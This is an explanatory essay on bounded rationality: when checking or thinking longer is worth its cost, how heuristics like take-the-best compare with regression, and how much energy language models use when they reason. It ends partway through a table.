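If an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and an error would cause a loss of 100, a check that catches 90% of errors is worth 0.1 × 100 × 0.9 = 9. A perfect check would be worth 10, only 1 more, just as the wind farm's cheap forecast was worth only 4.6 less than certainty.

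The rule also limits repeated checking. After the first check, about 1% of answers are wrong and undetected, so a second check that catches 90% of those is worth about 0.01 × 100 × 0.9 = 0.9. If each check costs 2, the agent should run the first and skip the second. The second check is worth even less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first.

The rule leaves out several costs. Finding an error rarely avoids the whole loss, because someone has to fix the answer. Checks also reject some right answers. If fixing an error costs 20, and the check wrongly rejects 5% of right answers at a cost of 20 each, the check is worth 0.09 × 80 − 0.9 × 0.05 × 20 = 6.3.

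The rule also assumes that the errors a check misses are no worse than the ones it catches. Suppose the errors it catches would each cause a loss of 50, and the ones it misses 550. The average loss is still 100, but the check now saves only 0.1 × 0.9 × 50 = 4.5. An agent that knows only the average would value the check at 9, twice what it is worth. The agent also has to estimate p and q, and it may be overconfident about both.

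### Choosing between cheap and expensive checks

An agent that answers many questions can learn from experience which checks to buy. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, propose a method that routes each answer to one of several cheap verifiers and pays for an expensive one only when necessary:

1. The method picks a cheap verifier at random, favouring those that have done well so far.
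2. The verifier scores the answer from 0 to 1. The method adjusts the score according to how many other attempts at the same question gave the same answer.
3. It accepts the answer if the adjusted score is high, rejects it if the score is low, and consults the expensive verifier if the score falls in between.
4. It occasionally consults the expensive verifier about clear cases too, since it would otherwise never discover that a cheap verifier was confidently wrong.

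It judges each cheap verifier by the formula

λ(s − g)² + (1 − λ)c,

where s is the adjusted score, g is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, c is the verifier's price, and lower totals are better. The squared term is the Brier score, so λ sets how much accuracy matters compared with cost.

In the tests, GPT-4o-mini answered the questions. Two small models served as cheap verifiers, priced at 0.1 and 0.2, and the expensive verifier was priced at 1. The table compares routing with using only one cheap verifier, backed by the same expensive one. For each measure, the single-verifier result comes from whichever cheap verifier did better.

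| Questions | Solved: single | Solved: routing | Wrong answers accepted: single | Wrong answers accepted: routing | Cost per answer: single | Cost per answer: routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 69.8% | 73.3% | 58% | 16% | 0.343 | 0.308 |
| Logic puzzles | 75.0% | 85.5% | 56% | 18% | 0.372 | 0.366 |
| Trivia | 80.5% | 83.3% | 33% | 20% | 0.293 | 0.278 |
| Algebra | 93.8% | 96.7% | 26% | 14% | 0.272 | 0.263 |

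Routing cost about a third as much as sending every answer to the expensive verifier. It cost only 2% to 10% less than using a single cheap verifier, and its main benefit over that verifier was accepting far fewer wrong answers. On the competition maths, routing used the cheaper of the two small models for 55% of easy problems but only 19% of hard ones.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from routing, because the method also adjusts scores using agreement between attempts. For the competition maths and trivia, the expensive verifier was GPT-4o, so any mistakes it made were treated as correct. Those mistakes can't account for all of the gains, because the gains also appear for the logic puzzles and algebra, where a program compared each answer with a known solution.

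## How much thinking is worth its cost

An agent can use computation to check an answer, compare more options, plan further ahead or refine an estimate. In each case, it has to decide when to stop. Economists, computer scientists and psychologists have proposed different standards for making this decision well.

Suppose a wind farm has a thousand offers for tomorrow's power and can accept only one. Each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. The terms are complicated, so the farm's computer must run a calculation costing 2 to find out what an offer is worth.

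An agent with unlimited computing power would immediately accept the best offer, which would almost certainly be worth nearly 100. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call this *perfect rationality* and point out that no real agent has it except in trivial environments. A computer that evaluated every offer would find the same one but spend 2,000 to gain 100.

### Four standards for limited agents

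The economist Herbert Simon proposed *satisficing*, which means setting an aspiration level and taking the first option that meets it. The farm's results depend heavily on the level it sets:

| Aspiration level | Offers evaluated (average) | Cost | Value of accepted offer (average) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 4 | 75 | 71 |
| 80 | 5 | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| 95 | 20 | 40 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

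All three levels are far better than evaluating everything, but the idea of satisficing gives no reason to choose one over another.

I. J. Good, who also proved the theorem about free evidence, gave a reason in 1971. His *type II rationality* means maximising expected utility after subtracting the cost of deliberation. If the best offer so far is worth b, the next has a (100 − b)/100 chance of beating it, and when it does, it is better by (100 − b)/2 on average. Evaluating the next offer therefore adds (100 − b)²/200 on average. This gain equals the evaluation cost of 2 when b is 80, so the farm should stop at the first offer worth at least 80.

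Now suppose the cost of a calculation depends on what other work the computer is delaying. It is 2 on half of all days and 8 on the rest, and finding out which requires a workload forecast that costs 3. With the forecast, the computer would stop at 80 on low-cost days and 60 on high-cost days, for an average net gain of 70, or 67 after subtracting the cost of the forecast. A program that skips the forecast and always stops at 68 gains about 68.4.

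This simpler program is never quite right, because it stops too early on days when thinking longer would do little harm and too late on days when it would do a lot. Russell and Subramanian argue that the standard should apply to programs, because programs are what designers control. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if no other program its machine can run would do better on average across the situations it will face. By this standard, the farm should prefer the program that always stops at 68, even though a better deliberation was possible every day.

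The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea, called *resource rationality*, to people. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes it as optimality under constraints. A researcher works out the best strategy for someone with certain goals, surroundings and mental operations, then compares it with what people do. If a human trader accepts the first offer worth at least 50, the researcher might conclude that evaluating an offer costs the trader 12.5, because that cost makes 50 the best stopping point.

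A researcher can make almost any behaviour look optimal by assuming the right cost. To guard against this, the researcher can predict what the trader will do in a new situation. If evaluating an offer costs 12.5, the trader should reject offers below about 129 when offers range up to 200. If the trader still accepts 50, that cost doesn't explain the trader's behaviour.

### The value of a computation

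Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a general way to decide whether to keep thinking. In simplified notation, the value of a computation c is

VOC(c) = E[maxₐ U(a | r)] − maxₐ U(a) − C(c).

- U(a) is the agent's present estimate of how good act a would be. The middle term is therefore what the agent expects if it stops thinking and takes the act that now looks best.
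- r is the result of the computation, which the agent doesn't yet know, and U(a | r) is its estimate once it does. The agent will then take the act that looks best. E averages the value of that choice over the possible results.
- C(c) is the cost of the time, the energy and any other use of the computer that the agent gives up.

If the farm has found an offer worth 70, the terms are 74.5, 70 and 2, so the next calculation is worth 2.5. If it has found an offer worth 90, the terms are 90.5, 90 and 2, so the next calculation would lose 1.5. Researchers have begun to train language models on the same trade-off, as Oh and Gobet describe.

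The first two terms look just like the value of information, but the farm observes nothing new when it evaluates an offer, since the full text was already in its files. A bet on the trillionth digit of π shows this more clearly. Suppose the bet wins 5 if the digit is a 7 and loses 1 otherwise. An agent that gives 7 a 10% chance expects to lose 0.4, so it declines. If it calculates the digit first, it can bet only when it will win, which is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on average. The calculation is worth running if it costs less than 0.5, although the agent learns nothing about the world that its evidence didn't already imply.

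Good's theorem leaves out the gain from thinking alone, because it assumes that deduction takes no time or effort. Good later wrote about "dynamic" probabilities, which change through thinking, without new evidence.

The theorem's guarantee for free evidence also doesn't cover unfinished thinking. A chess program might search far enough ahead to find that it can capture a queen, but stop one move before finding that its opponent then wins the game. Its new estimate is then worse than its old one. A capable agent can learn which stopping points tend to mislead it and avoid them, but that takes experience.

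### How many samples are enough

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) applied this reasoning to an agent that thinks by imagining examples. In the paper, a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel imagines possible traffic patterns, each in proportion to how likely it is given the driver's evidence, and takes the route that is faster in most of them.

Suppose the evidence gives the bridge a 0.7 chance of being faster. If q is the chance that most samples favour the bridge, the driver is right with probability

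0.7q + 0.3(1 − q).

One sample favours the bridge 70% of the time, so the driver is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. In the last column of the table, a right choice earns $1 and a wrong choice earns nothing.

| Samples | Chance of choosing the bridge | Chance of being right | Price per sample at which this number is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a coin toss) | 50% | 50% | above 8 cents |
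| 1 | 70% | 58% | 1.7 to 8 cents |
| 3 | 78.4% | 61.4% | 1.1 to 1.7 cents |
| 5 | 83.7% | 63.5% | 0.7 to 1.1 cents |
| Unlimited | 100% | 70% | free |

The first sample adds eight percentage points, so it is worth 8 cents. The next two together add only 3.4 points, or about 1.7 cents each. One sample is enough if each costs between about 1.7 and 8 cents. However cheap samples become, the driver can't be right more than 70% of the time on the existing evidence. Doing better requires new information, such as a traffic report.

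Vul and colleagues account for the time thinking takes, since a driver who thinks for longer makes fewer decisions. They also assume that the driver doesn't know how clear-cut each choice is. If every probability is equally likely, one sample raises the driver's average accuracy from 50% to 67%, and unlimited samples raise it only to 75%. When a mistake loses as much as a success gains, they find that one sample is best as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample. When mistakes carry no penalty, the best number of samples is zero or one until acting takes about 25 times as long as drawing a sample.

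A probability of 0.7 is nearly the worst case for deciding from one sample. If the two routes are almost equally good, thinking hardly matters, and if one is almost certainly better, the first sample will usually show it. More samples help most between these extremes. At a probability of 0.7 and with the same penalty for mistakes, three samples are already better than one when acting takes four times as long as sampling. So an agent that can recognise moderately difficult decisions should think about them for longer than is best on average.

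The conclusion holds in several variations. An agent that stops as soon as one option is far enough ahead uses about as many samples on average as one that fixes the number beforehand. With 32 options, the best number of samples can reach 75 if each takes very little time, but one is still best over a wide range of sampling times. For choices along a scale, Vul and colleagues compare the problem to throwing a ball of paper into a bin. Careful aim helps from across the room, but there is no point in it from the top of the Empire State Building or when the bin is an inch below your hand.

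People may behave somewhat like this. In many experiments, people choose an option that pays off 70% of the time on about 70% of trials, though they would earn more by choosing it every time. An agent that drew one sample per decision would do the same. Across 25 such experiments, Vul and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between how much money was at stake and how many samples people seemed to use. That fits the theory, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so higher stakes may not be why people chose better.

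The theory has two important limits. It assumes that the agent can draw samples that match its evidence, which is extremely slow for some networks of probabilities. It also assumes that every decision has one right answer with the same reward. Suppose an act usually gains 1 but has a 1% chance of losing 1,000, so that it loses about 9 on average. An agent that draws five samples will miss the disaster 95% of the time and go ahead. To avoid this mistake, it would have to sample rare disasters more often than they occur and then correct for the oversampling.

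### Whether deciding how long to think leads to a regress

An agent has to estimate the value of a computation, and the estimate takes computation too. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of someone saving for retirement. Before choosing an amount, the saver has to choose a way of thinking about it, and before that, a way of choosing how to think. If rationality requires the best choice at every level, the saver may never finish deciding, and so never save anything.

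One reply is that agents can learn how long to think. Oh and Gobet describe a model by Lieder and Griffiths in which an agent learns from experience which strategy suits which kind of problem. After thousands of offers, the farm's computer can remember which stopping points worked well. This answer is good for familiar decisions but helps less with a decision unlike any the agent has made before.

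Russell and Wefald's reply is to use estimates that take little computation and look only one step ahead. The agent estimates what it would gain from one more computation if it had to act immediately afterwards. This works perfectly for the farm's offers when their range and the cost of a calculation are known. It fails for the driver, because a second sample can at most produce a tie, which gives no reason to switch routes. The estimated gain is therefore zero, and the driver stops after one sample even if sampling takes almost no effort. Looking two samples ahead would fix this, but planning further ahead takes more computation, which brings back the regress.

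A designer can also do this thinking in advance. Russell and Subramanian prove that when each unit of time lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount, the best program of the kind they study runs a single procedure, the one whose quality minus the loss from time is highest. The agent then doesn't have to work out how much to deliberate. If the farm's designer spends 300 working out that 68 is the best stopping point, and the farm uses it for a thousand days, that comes to only 0.3 a day.

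The designer's problem is harder if the agent may have to act at any moment. In one of their examples, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten seconds. Running only the 7-second procedure is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average, because it has a 30% chance of finishing in time. Running only the 5-second one is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

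Designers have limits too, since a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, too many to test for the one that plays chess best. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker standard. Roughly, a program meets it if running on a machine faster by some fixed factor would let it match the best program on hard enough problems.

The philosopher Jon Elster's solution is to stop at some level of deliberation and satisfice, which means accepting an option that is good enough. Thorstad objects that satisficing raises the same questions, since someone has to choose what counts as good enough and the order in which to consider the options. He prefers to treat each level as a separate problem with its own best answer. At high levels, the best answer is usually not to deliberate at all, because the effort would outweigh any possible benefit.

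Thorstad's answer is a convincing account of what is best. The farm could gain at most 1.6 a day from knowing what its calculations cost, so it shouldn't spend 3 to find out. But the farm's computer can't confirm at every level that stopping was right, so some of its thinking must rest on habits or design choices it hasn't examined.

### Whether a cheaply formed belief can be rational

An agent that stops thinking at the right time may still end up with a bad belief. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Thorstad cites evidence that people facing such problems sense the risk of error. If little is at stake and the shortcut usually works, relying on it may be sensible.

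On Simon's view, a belief or action is rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, so the answer "10 cents" could be fully rational. Thorstad thinks this goes too far, because people who see their mistake withdraw the answer instead of defending it. He judges the belief and the thinking separately, so the belief can be irrational even though the person was right not to think longer. He blames "attitudes rather than agents" in The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds* (2024).

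On Thorstad's view, the person who answered "10 cents" may have reasoned exactly as they should, and a more careful method would have wasted effort. This goes further than excusing the mistake, as we might for someone who reasoned badly because they were exhausted.

Thorstad develops this view in his book *Inquiry Under Bounds*, which opposes a "Standard Picture" on which rationality consists entirely of requirements such as consistency and coherence (Blog of the APA, *Recently Published Book Spotlight Inquiry Under Bounds*, 2024). Thorstad thinks that rational inquiry is whatever inquiry does the most good after subtracting drawbacks such as effort, where the goods include knowledge and accuracy.

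In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Jennifer Carr defends the older ideal by arguing that what someone ought to believe depends on which of their limits we hold fixed. Someone with a library book due at six ought to return it by six. But if we take it as given that they are an hour away at 5:40, they ought to return it tomorrow. Similarly, we can excuse people for limited memory but not for wishful thinking, or for both, or for neither. Carr sees no principled place to draw the line, so she concludes that only the ideal standard, which makes no allowance for cognitive limits, doesn't depend on convention or context. She still thinks the less demanding standards have a place.

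In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad replies that we should hold fixed an agent's cognitive architecture, meaning the features of its mind that stay constant across time and tasks. This includes the capacity of someone's working memory but not their choice of an unreliable shortcut. The distinction is reasonable for people, who can't enlarge their working memory in the middle of a decision. It is less clear for an AI that can rent more processors during a task, because its computing power is then partly a choice, limited by its budget.

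Thorstad's standard may also be so demanding that most human thinking fails it. In the *Symposium Introduction* to Syndicate's debate about the book, Z Quanbeck argues that if rational inquiry must do the most good possible, hardly anyone inquires rationally. People who read celebrity gossip, for example, could be learning how to help others instead. Quanbeck prefers to say that an inquiry can be rational in one respect, such as accuracy, even if it was not worth pursuing. Thorstad replies that good options are often easy to find even when the best one isn't, and that rationality could come in degrees. This reply is sensible, but it makes his original standard less strict.

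### Accuracy against coherence

Thorstad also argues that limited agents often face a trade-off between accuracy and coherence. An agent that uses a different specialised method for each question may contradict itself, while one that uses a single simple method stays consistent but makes larger errors.

Suppose the true chance of rain is 80%. One forecaster uses separate methods to predict rain and dry weather, and assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. These are incoherent because they add up to 1.1. Another forecaster uses one crude method and assigns 0.6 and 0.4, which are coherent. Brier's original rule adds the two squared errors, so lower scores are better. Under this rule, the incoherent forecaster has an expected score of 0.33 and the coherent one 0.40.

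As with other contradictory beliefs, a coherent alternative scores better whatever happens. Switching to 0.75 and 0.25 would improve the first forecaster's score by 0.005, but adopting the crude method would worsen it by 0.07, fourteen times as much.

A forecaster whose two probabilities are inconsistent should fix them, because doing so takes only a little arithmetic. With hundreds of logically linked beliefs, even checking whether they are consistent can be NP-hard. An agent with that many beliefs should fix the contradictions that are easy to find or likely to affect a decision, and use the rest of its computation to make its beliefs more accurate.

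## How heuristics reach useful accuracy with less work

When exact inference or long deliberation would take more work than it is worth, an agent can use a heuristic, a procedure that ignores information or skips computation to reach a usable answer with less effort. On some problems this answer is more accurate than the one the longer method would give, and psychologists and statisticians disagree about why.

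### Take-the-best and tallying

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, studied the problem of judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants from a few yes-or-no facts, or *cues*. A cue's *validity* is how often it points to the larger city when only one of the two has the feature. Here are four of their nine cues for four cities:

| Cue | Validity | Essen | Bremen | Leipzig | Bochum |
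|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has been an exposition site | 91% | yes | no | yes | no |
| Has a top-league football team | 87% | no | yes | no | yes |
| Is on the Intercity rail line | 78% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Is a state capital | 77% | no | yes | no | no |
| *Population* | | 627,000 | 551,000 | 511,000 | 396,000 |

*Take-the-best* has three steps:

1. Look up the most valid cue for both cities.
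2. If only one city has the feature, choose that city and stop.
3. Otherwise, go on to the next cue. If none of them separates the cities, guess.

*Tallying* counts how many of the features each city has and chooses the city with more, or guesses if they tie.

For Essen and Bremen, take-the-best stops at the first cue and correctly chooses Essen, while tallying wrongly chooses Bremen by three features to two. For Bremen and Leipzig, take-the-best wrongly chooses Leipzig on the first cue, and tallying correctly chooses Bremen. For Bremen and Bochum, both heuristics correctly choose Bremen, but take-the-best has to go through all four cues.

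A statistician would more likely use *multiple regression*, which gives each cue a weight, allows for overlap between cues, and adds up the results. Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the methods on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 largest German cities, using simulated people who knew different amounts about the cities. On average, take-the-best got 65.8% of the pairs right, regression 65.7% and tallying 65.6%. Take-the-best looked up about six pieces of information per pair, while the other two always used all twenty.

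### Two explanations of their success

The conventional explanation, which John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson gave in 1993, is that people use heuristics to save effort and accept some loss of accuracy. Resource rationality applies the same reasoning to thinking in general. On this view, an agent with free information and unlimited time would have no reason to use heuristics.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that ignoring information can make an agent more accurate, even when using it would cost nothing. They call such cases *less-is-more effects*. Their main evidence is a comparison that Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein made in 1999 across 20 sets of real data, on subjects such as house prices, school dropout rates and how long mammals sleep. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, give the averages:

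| Method | Cues used | Accuracy in fitting | Accuracy in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist (take-the-best with cues in random order) | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Each method answered questions about the cases it had learned from (fitting) and about new cases (prediction). The effort explanation accounts for the fitting results, where regression used the most information and did best, but not for the prediction results, where regression used three times as many cues as take-the-best and got fewer answers right.

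The comparison was somewhat unfair to regression, because it reduced measurements such as living space to "above or below the middle value", discarding detail that regression could have used. But Gigerenzer and Brighton report that on the city problem, take-the-best also predicted better than more flexible methods, including decision trees, however many of the cities the methods learned from. The data set had only 83 cities, so every method had little data to learn from.

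A different less-is-more effect comes from not recognising names. Someone who is asked which of two cities is larger, and who has heard of every city but knows nothing else about them, must guess and gets 50% right. Someone who has heard of half the cities will recognise exactly one in about half of all pairs, and can choose that one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that American students would be right about 80% of the time in such pairs, so the total is about 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%. An AI that has read about every city can't use this cue, but it could count how often each city appears in its reading, which probably carries more information.

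### Why a biased rule can predict better

Regression's losses in prediction have a standard statistical explanation. If an agent learned from many different samples of the same size, its average squared error would be

expected error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the distance between a method's average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

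Suppose a wind farm's turbines produce 50 units a day on average. A new turbine will average 52, but nobody knows this yet. Its daily output has a standard deviation of 10, which adds 10² = 100 to the expected squared error of any prediction. A rule that always predicts 50 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its expected squared error is 2² + 0 + 100 = 104. Another rule predicts the average of the turbine's own first n days. It has no bias, but its variance is 100/n, so after five days its expected squared error is 0 + 20 + 100 = 120. The biased rule predicts better until day 25, when the two errors are equal.

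Brighton (2020), in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, finds the same reversal in real data about a burglar in Baltimore County. A simple method guesses that the burglar lives at the average position of the crimes. A more complex method estimates a probability for every place on the map. Given all 15 burglaries, the complex method finds the home almost exactly, while the simple one misses by about 1.5 km. With fewer than nine burglaries, the simple method is more accurate on average, because its guess depends much less on which burglaries are in the sample. The data cover only one offender, so the complex method's near-perfect result may be partly luck.

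Take-the-best and tallying also keep variance low. Tallying weights all cues equally, and take-the-best only ranks them, without adjusting for how they overlap. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested a version of take-the-best that adjusts for overlap. This version fit known data better, but on the city problem it predicted only about as well as the complex methods.

In one of their artificial environments, however, the version that allows for overlap predicted better. Gigerenzer and his colleagues therefore judge a heuristic by how well it suits its environment, which they call *ecological rationality*. Take-the-best suits problems in which each cue outweighs all the later ones together. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three cues total 7 and cannot overturn the first, so take-the-best gives the same answers as adding up all the weights. Tallying tends to do well when outcomes are hard to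 predict, cues overlap, and there are at most about ten cases per cue.

Investment is a good example of a noisy problem. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a study that compared 14 sophisticated ways of dividing money among funds with giving each fund an equal share. The sophisticated methods had ten years of market data to learn from, but none consistently earned better returns.

### Whether ignoring information is ever best

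Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept that heuristics can beat regression but deny that ignoring information is the best response to scarce data. A Bayesian agent starts with a *prior*, its probabilities before it sees the data, and a stronger prior takes more data to change. Always predicting 50 is like having an infinitely strong prior that the new turbine is average. Using only the turbine's own output is like having no prior at all. The best prediction usually lies between the two:

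| Days of data | Error: always 50 | Error: turbine's own average | Error: best blend | Weight on the data in the best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 104 | 120 | 103.3 | 17% |
| 25 | 104 | 104 | 102 | 50% |
| 100 | 104 | 101 | 100.8 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 104 | 100.1 | 100.1 | 98% |

Parpart and colleagues prove that regression with a prior turns into tallying or take-the-best, depending on the prior, as the prior gets stronger. For tallying, they start with a regression in which it is already fixed whether each cue counts for or against a city, and add a prior that the weights are small. As this prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero but their ratios approach 1, so adding them up becomes the same as counting cues. For take-the-best, the prior instead reduces the influence of what the data show about overlap between cues. In the limit, the agent acts on the most valid cue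 that separates the options.

They then tried priors of many strengths on the 20 data sets from the 1999 comparison. An intermediate strength gave the best predictions in every one, so using all the information cautiously was better than ignoring some of it. When the methods were given each cue's direction in advance, even ordinary regression did better than tallying. This suggests that regression had done worse than tallying partly because it sometimes got a cue's direction wrong.

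The best strength in these tests was identified only after the outcomes were known, but an agent has to choose one beforehand. A bad choice can produce more error than the heuristic alone. If the wind farm gave half the weight to five days of data, its expected error would be 106, compared with 104 for always predicting 50. With so little data, blending beats the heuristic only if the data get less than a third of the weight.

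Brighton defends heuristics more generally. A Bayesian method is guaranteed to make the best use of data only if its assumptions correctly describe how the data arise. Brighton thinks much of the uncertainty in the natural world can't be quantified, so it makes more sense to ask which of the available methods predicts better than to look for an optimal one. This argument weakens the theoretical guarantee, but not the finding that intermediate priors beat the heuristics on real data.

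Agents can also use their training data to choose a reasonable blend of equal and fitted weights. In *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris*, Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019) tested a regression that pulls its weights towards one another. They chose the strength of the pull by repeatedly holding back part of the training data and checking the regression's predictions against that part. In simulated problems where the direction of each cue was known, the regression beat equal weights and the other methods tested when data were scarce, and matched the best of them when data were plentiful. Its advantage shrank when the directions were unknown.

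The less-is-more claim is therefore defensible only if it means that ignoring information can be better than using it badly. An agent that can tune its methods will usually do better by giving weak evidence a small weight than by ignoring it. Parpart and colleagues concede that the intermediate methods may take too much computation for a brain. If so, the effort explanation is right after all, because the brain would be giving up some accuracy to save work.

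### When heuristics fail

Take-the-best fails when several weaker cues together should outweigh the strongest, as with Bremen and Leipzig. Such failures can matter more than average accuracy suggests. Todd and Gigerenzer describe a short procedure for classifying heart attack patients. A patient whose systolic blood pressure is below 91 is at high risk. Otherwise, anyone under 62.5 is at low risk, and an older patient is at high risk only if their heart rate shows a certain abnormality. These three questions classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods. But a 50-year-old with normal blood pressure counts as low risk even if every other measurement is alarming. Such patients may be too rare to affect the average much, but misclassifying one could be fatal.

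A change in the environment can also make a heuristic fail. Todd and Gigerenzer argue that simple heuristics keep working under moderate change, because the most important cues tend to stay important. That is plausible, but take-the-best becomes much less accurate if its first cue stops working. In a quarter of all city pairs, only one city has been an exposition site. If the validity of this first cue fell from 91% to 50%, take-the-best with the four cues above would lose about ten percentage points of accuracy overall. Tallying would lose less, since the other cues could outweigh the useless one.

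An agent can sometimes act successfully by making small adjustments, without an accurate belief about the relevant facts. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe how a baseball fielder can catch a high ball without estimating where it will land. Once the ball is high in the air, the fielder watches it and runs at whatever speed keeps the angle of their gaze constant. Earlier in its flight, the fielder has to run so that the ball appears to rise at a constant rate.

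The way a test is set up can make a heuristic look more accurate than it is. Gigerenzer and Goldstein tried a variant called take-the-last, which starts with whichever cue settled the previous comparison. At first it beat every other method by about ten percentage points. They had paired the largest city with all the others, then the next largest, and so on, so a cue that favoured the larger city once was likely to do so again. When they put the pairs in random order, the lead disappeared.

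Opponents can exploit heuristics. Male toads judge a rival's size by the pitch of its croak, so a small toad with a deep croak may scare off a larger one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also mention Benetton, whose advertising made the brand familiar without describing its clothes. Such advertising can work because shoppers tend to choose names they recognise.

Take-the-best is especially easy to exploit because an opponent may have to fake only one cue. If a shopping AI always chooses the seller with the highest customer rating, a dishonest seller can win every sale by buying fake reviews. Choosing cues at random would make the AI harder to manipulate, but it lowered predictive accuracy from 71% to 65% in the 20 data sets. A better defence is to rely on cues that are hard to fake, such as a long record of completed deliveries.

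### What changes with vast data

More data lowers variance, so the statistical case for ignoring information gets weaker. In one of the 20 data sets, on house prices, Parpart and colleagues found that take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training comparisons but worse after 100. For the wind turbine, always predicting 50 is clearly the worst method after 1,000 days.

An AI with vast data may still have very little about a particular question. A new turbine has only a few days of output, and a burglar may have committed only five crimes. Older records may be misleading if conditions have changed. But data about similar cases can help the AI choose a sensible prior. If thousands of earlier turbines typically differed from the average by about 2 units, the AI can calculate the blends in the table and has little reason to ignore the new turbine's output.

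The heuristic still saves computation, but not immediately. An agent must first make 3,403 × 9 = 30,627 comparisons to order the nine cues using all 83 cities. It can then reuse that order for every later question.

Adding up eight numbers takes a computer almost no work, so using fewer cues matters most when each cue is hard to obtain, for instance because it requires a blood test, a long simulation or reading a large document. Suppose ample data gave regression the same two-point lead over take-the-best in prediction that it had in fitting. Regression would still use 5.3 more cues per question, so the extra accuracy would be worthwhile only if obtaining each cue took less than about 0.4% of the effort that a right answer is worth.

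## Accuracy and energy in today's language models

A language model generates its output one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Many recent models can also generate *reasoning tokens* to work through a problem before answering, and users can often turn this off. Generating each token uses electricity, so researchers can measure how much energy a more accurate answer uses.

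### What reasoning adds

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs Across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (Yang and Armour, 2026) reports how much energy 86 freely downloadable models used on seven benchmarks. The benchmarks test instruction following, general knowledge, science, two levels of maths, coding and the use of software tools. The models ran on six hardware platforms, ranging from a consumer graphics card to a server with eight high-end processors.

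In each of 44 comparisons, the same model ran on the same hardware with reasoning off and then on. Reasoning multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points out of 100. Models that scored well without reasoning tended to gain less. In eight comparisons, the score fell.

Some of those losses came from a limit on output length. With reasoning on, 17% of responses hit the limit before finishing, compared with 3% with reasoning off, and an unfinished response usually counts as wrong. Raising the limit helps but takes more energy. When Yang and Armour let four models go beyond 32,000 tokens, scores on a competition-maths test rose by 7 to 25 points, and the models used up to 6.1 times as much energy.

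The study compared models using the *Pareto frontier*, the set of models that no other model beats on score or energy without doing worse on the other. Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning is not on the frontier, so someone who cares only about score and energy has no reason to choose it. It scored 77.6 and used 1,307 watt-hours on a typical benchmark, while Gemma-4-26B-A4B without reasoning scored 79.5 and used 49 watt-hours.

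Only 21 of the 82 combinations of model and reasoning mode in the main comparison were on the frontier. The rest typically used between 2.6 and 4.8 times as much energy as an alternative that scored at least as well. So most users could save energy without losing accuracy by choosing a better combination.

On the frontier, more accuracy takes more energy. Yang and Armour divided the models into three tiers by the memory they need. In each tier, a model with reasoning had the top score, but a model without reasoning scored within five points of it using a sixth to a quarter of the energy.

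Whether five points are worth that much depends on what a right answer is worth. Among models that got at least 5% of competition maths questions right, each correct answer took between 0.54 and 50 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for between about three minutes and five hours. Even among models that got at least 80% right, the range was 1.5 to 50 watt-hours. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, 50 watt-hours cost one cent, so the cost of electricity alone is rarely a good reason to accept a wrong answer to an important question.

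These figures cover only the processors that run the models. Yang and Armour cite Google's estimate that total energy is about 1.7 times higher once idle machines, cooling and other equipment are included. They also kept the hardware fully busy during these measurements. When they instead ran seven setups one request at a time, each token took 6.6 times as much energy on average.

### Why long reasoning costs more per token

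To generate a token, a model reads back stored data about all the tokens before it, so the ten-thousandth token takes more work than the hundredth. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, turn this into a formula. For a prompt of m tokens and an output of n tokens, it has the form

E = A·m + B·n + C·n·(m + n/2).

The first term is the energy for processing the prompt, the second is the energy for the fixed work on each new token, and the third is the energy for reading back earlier tokens. A, B and C depend on the model's size and design. Because the third term contains n², doubling a long output can nearly quadruple its energy. The formula's predictions for 13 older models were off by 12% on average.

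Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues combined its predictions with another study's accuracy figures for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition maths. The last column below shows the extra energy at each step divided by the extra share of questions answered correctly.

| Tokens generated | Accuracy | Energy per question (joules) | Accuracy per kilojoule (percentage points) | Energy per additional right answer (joules) |
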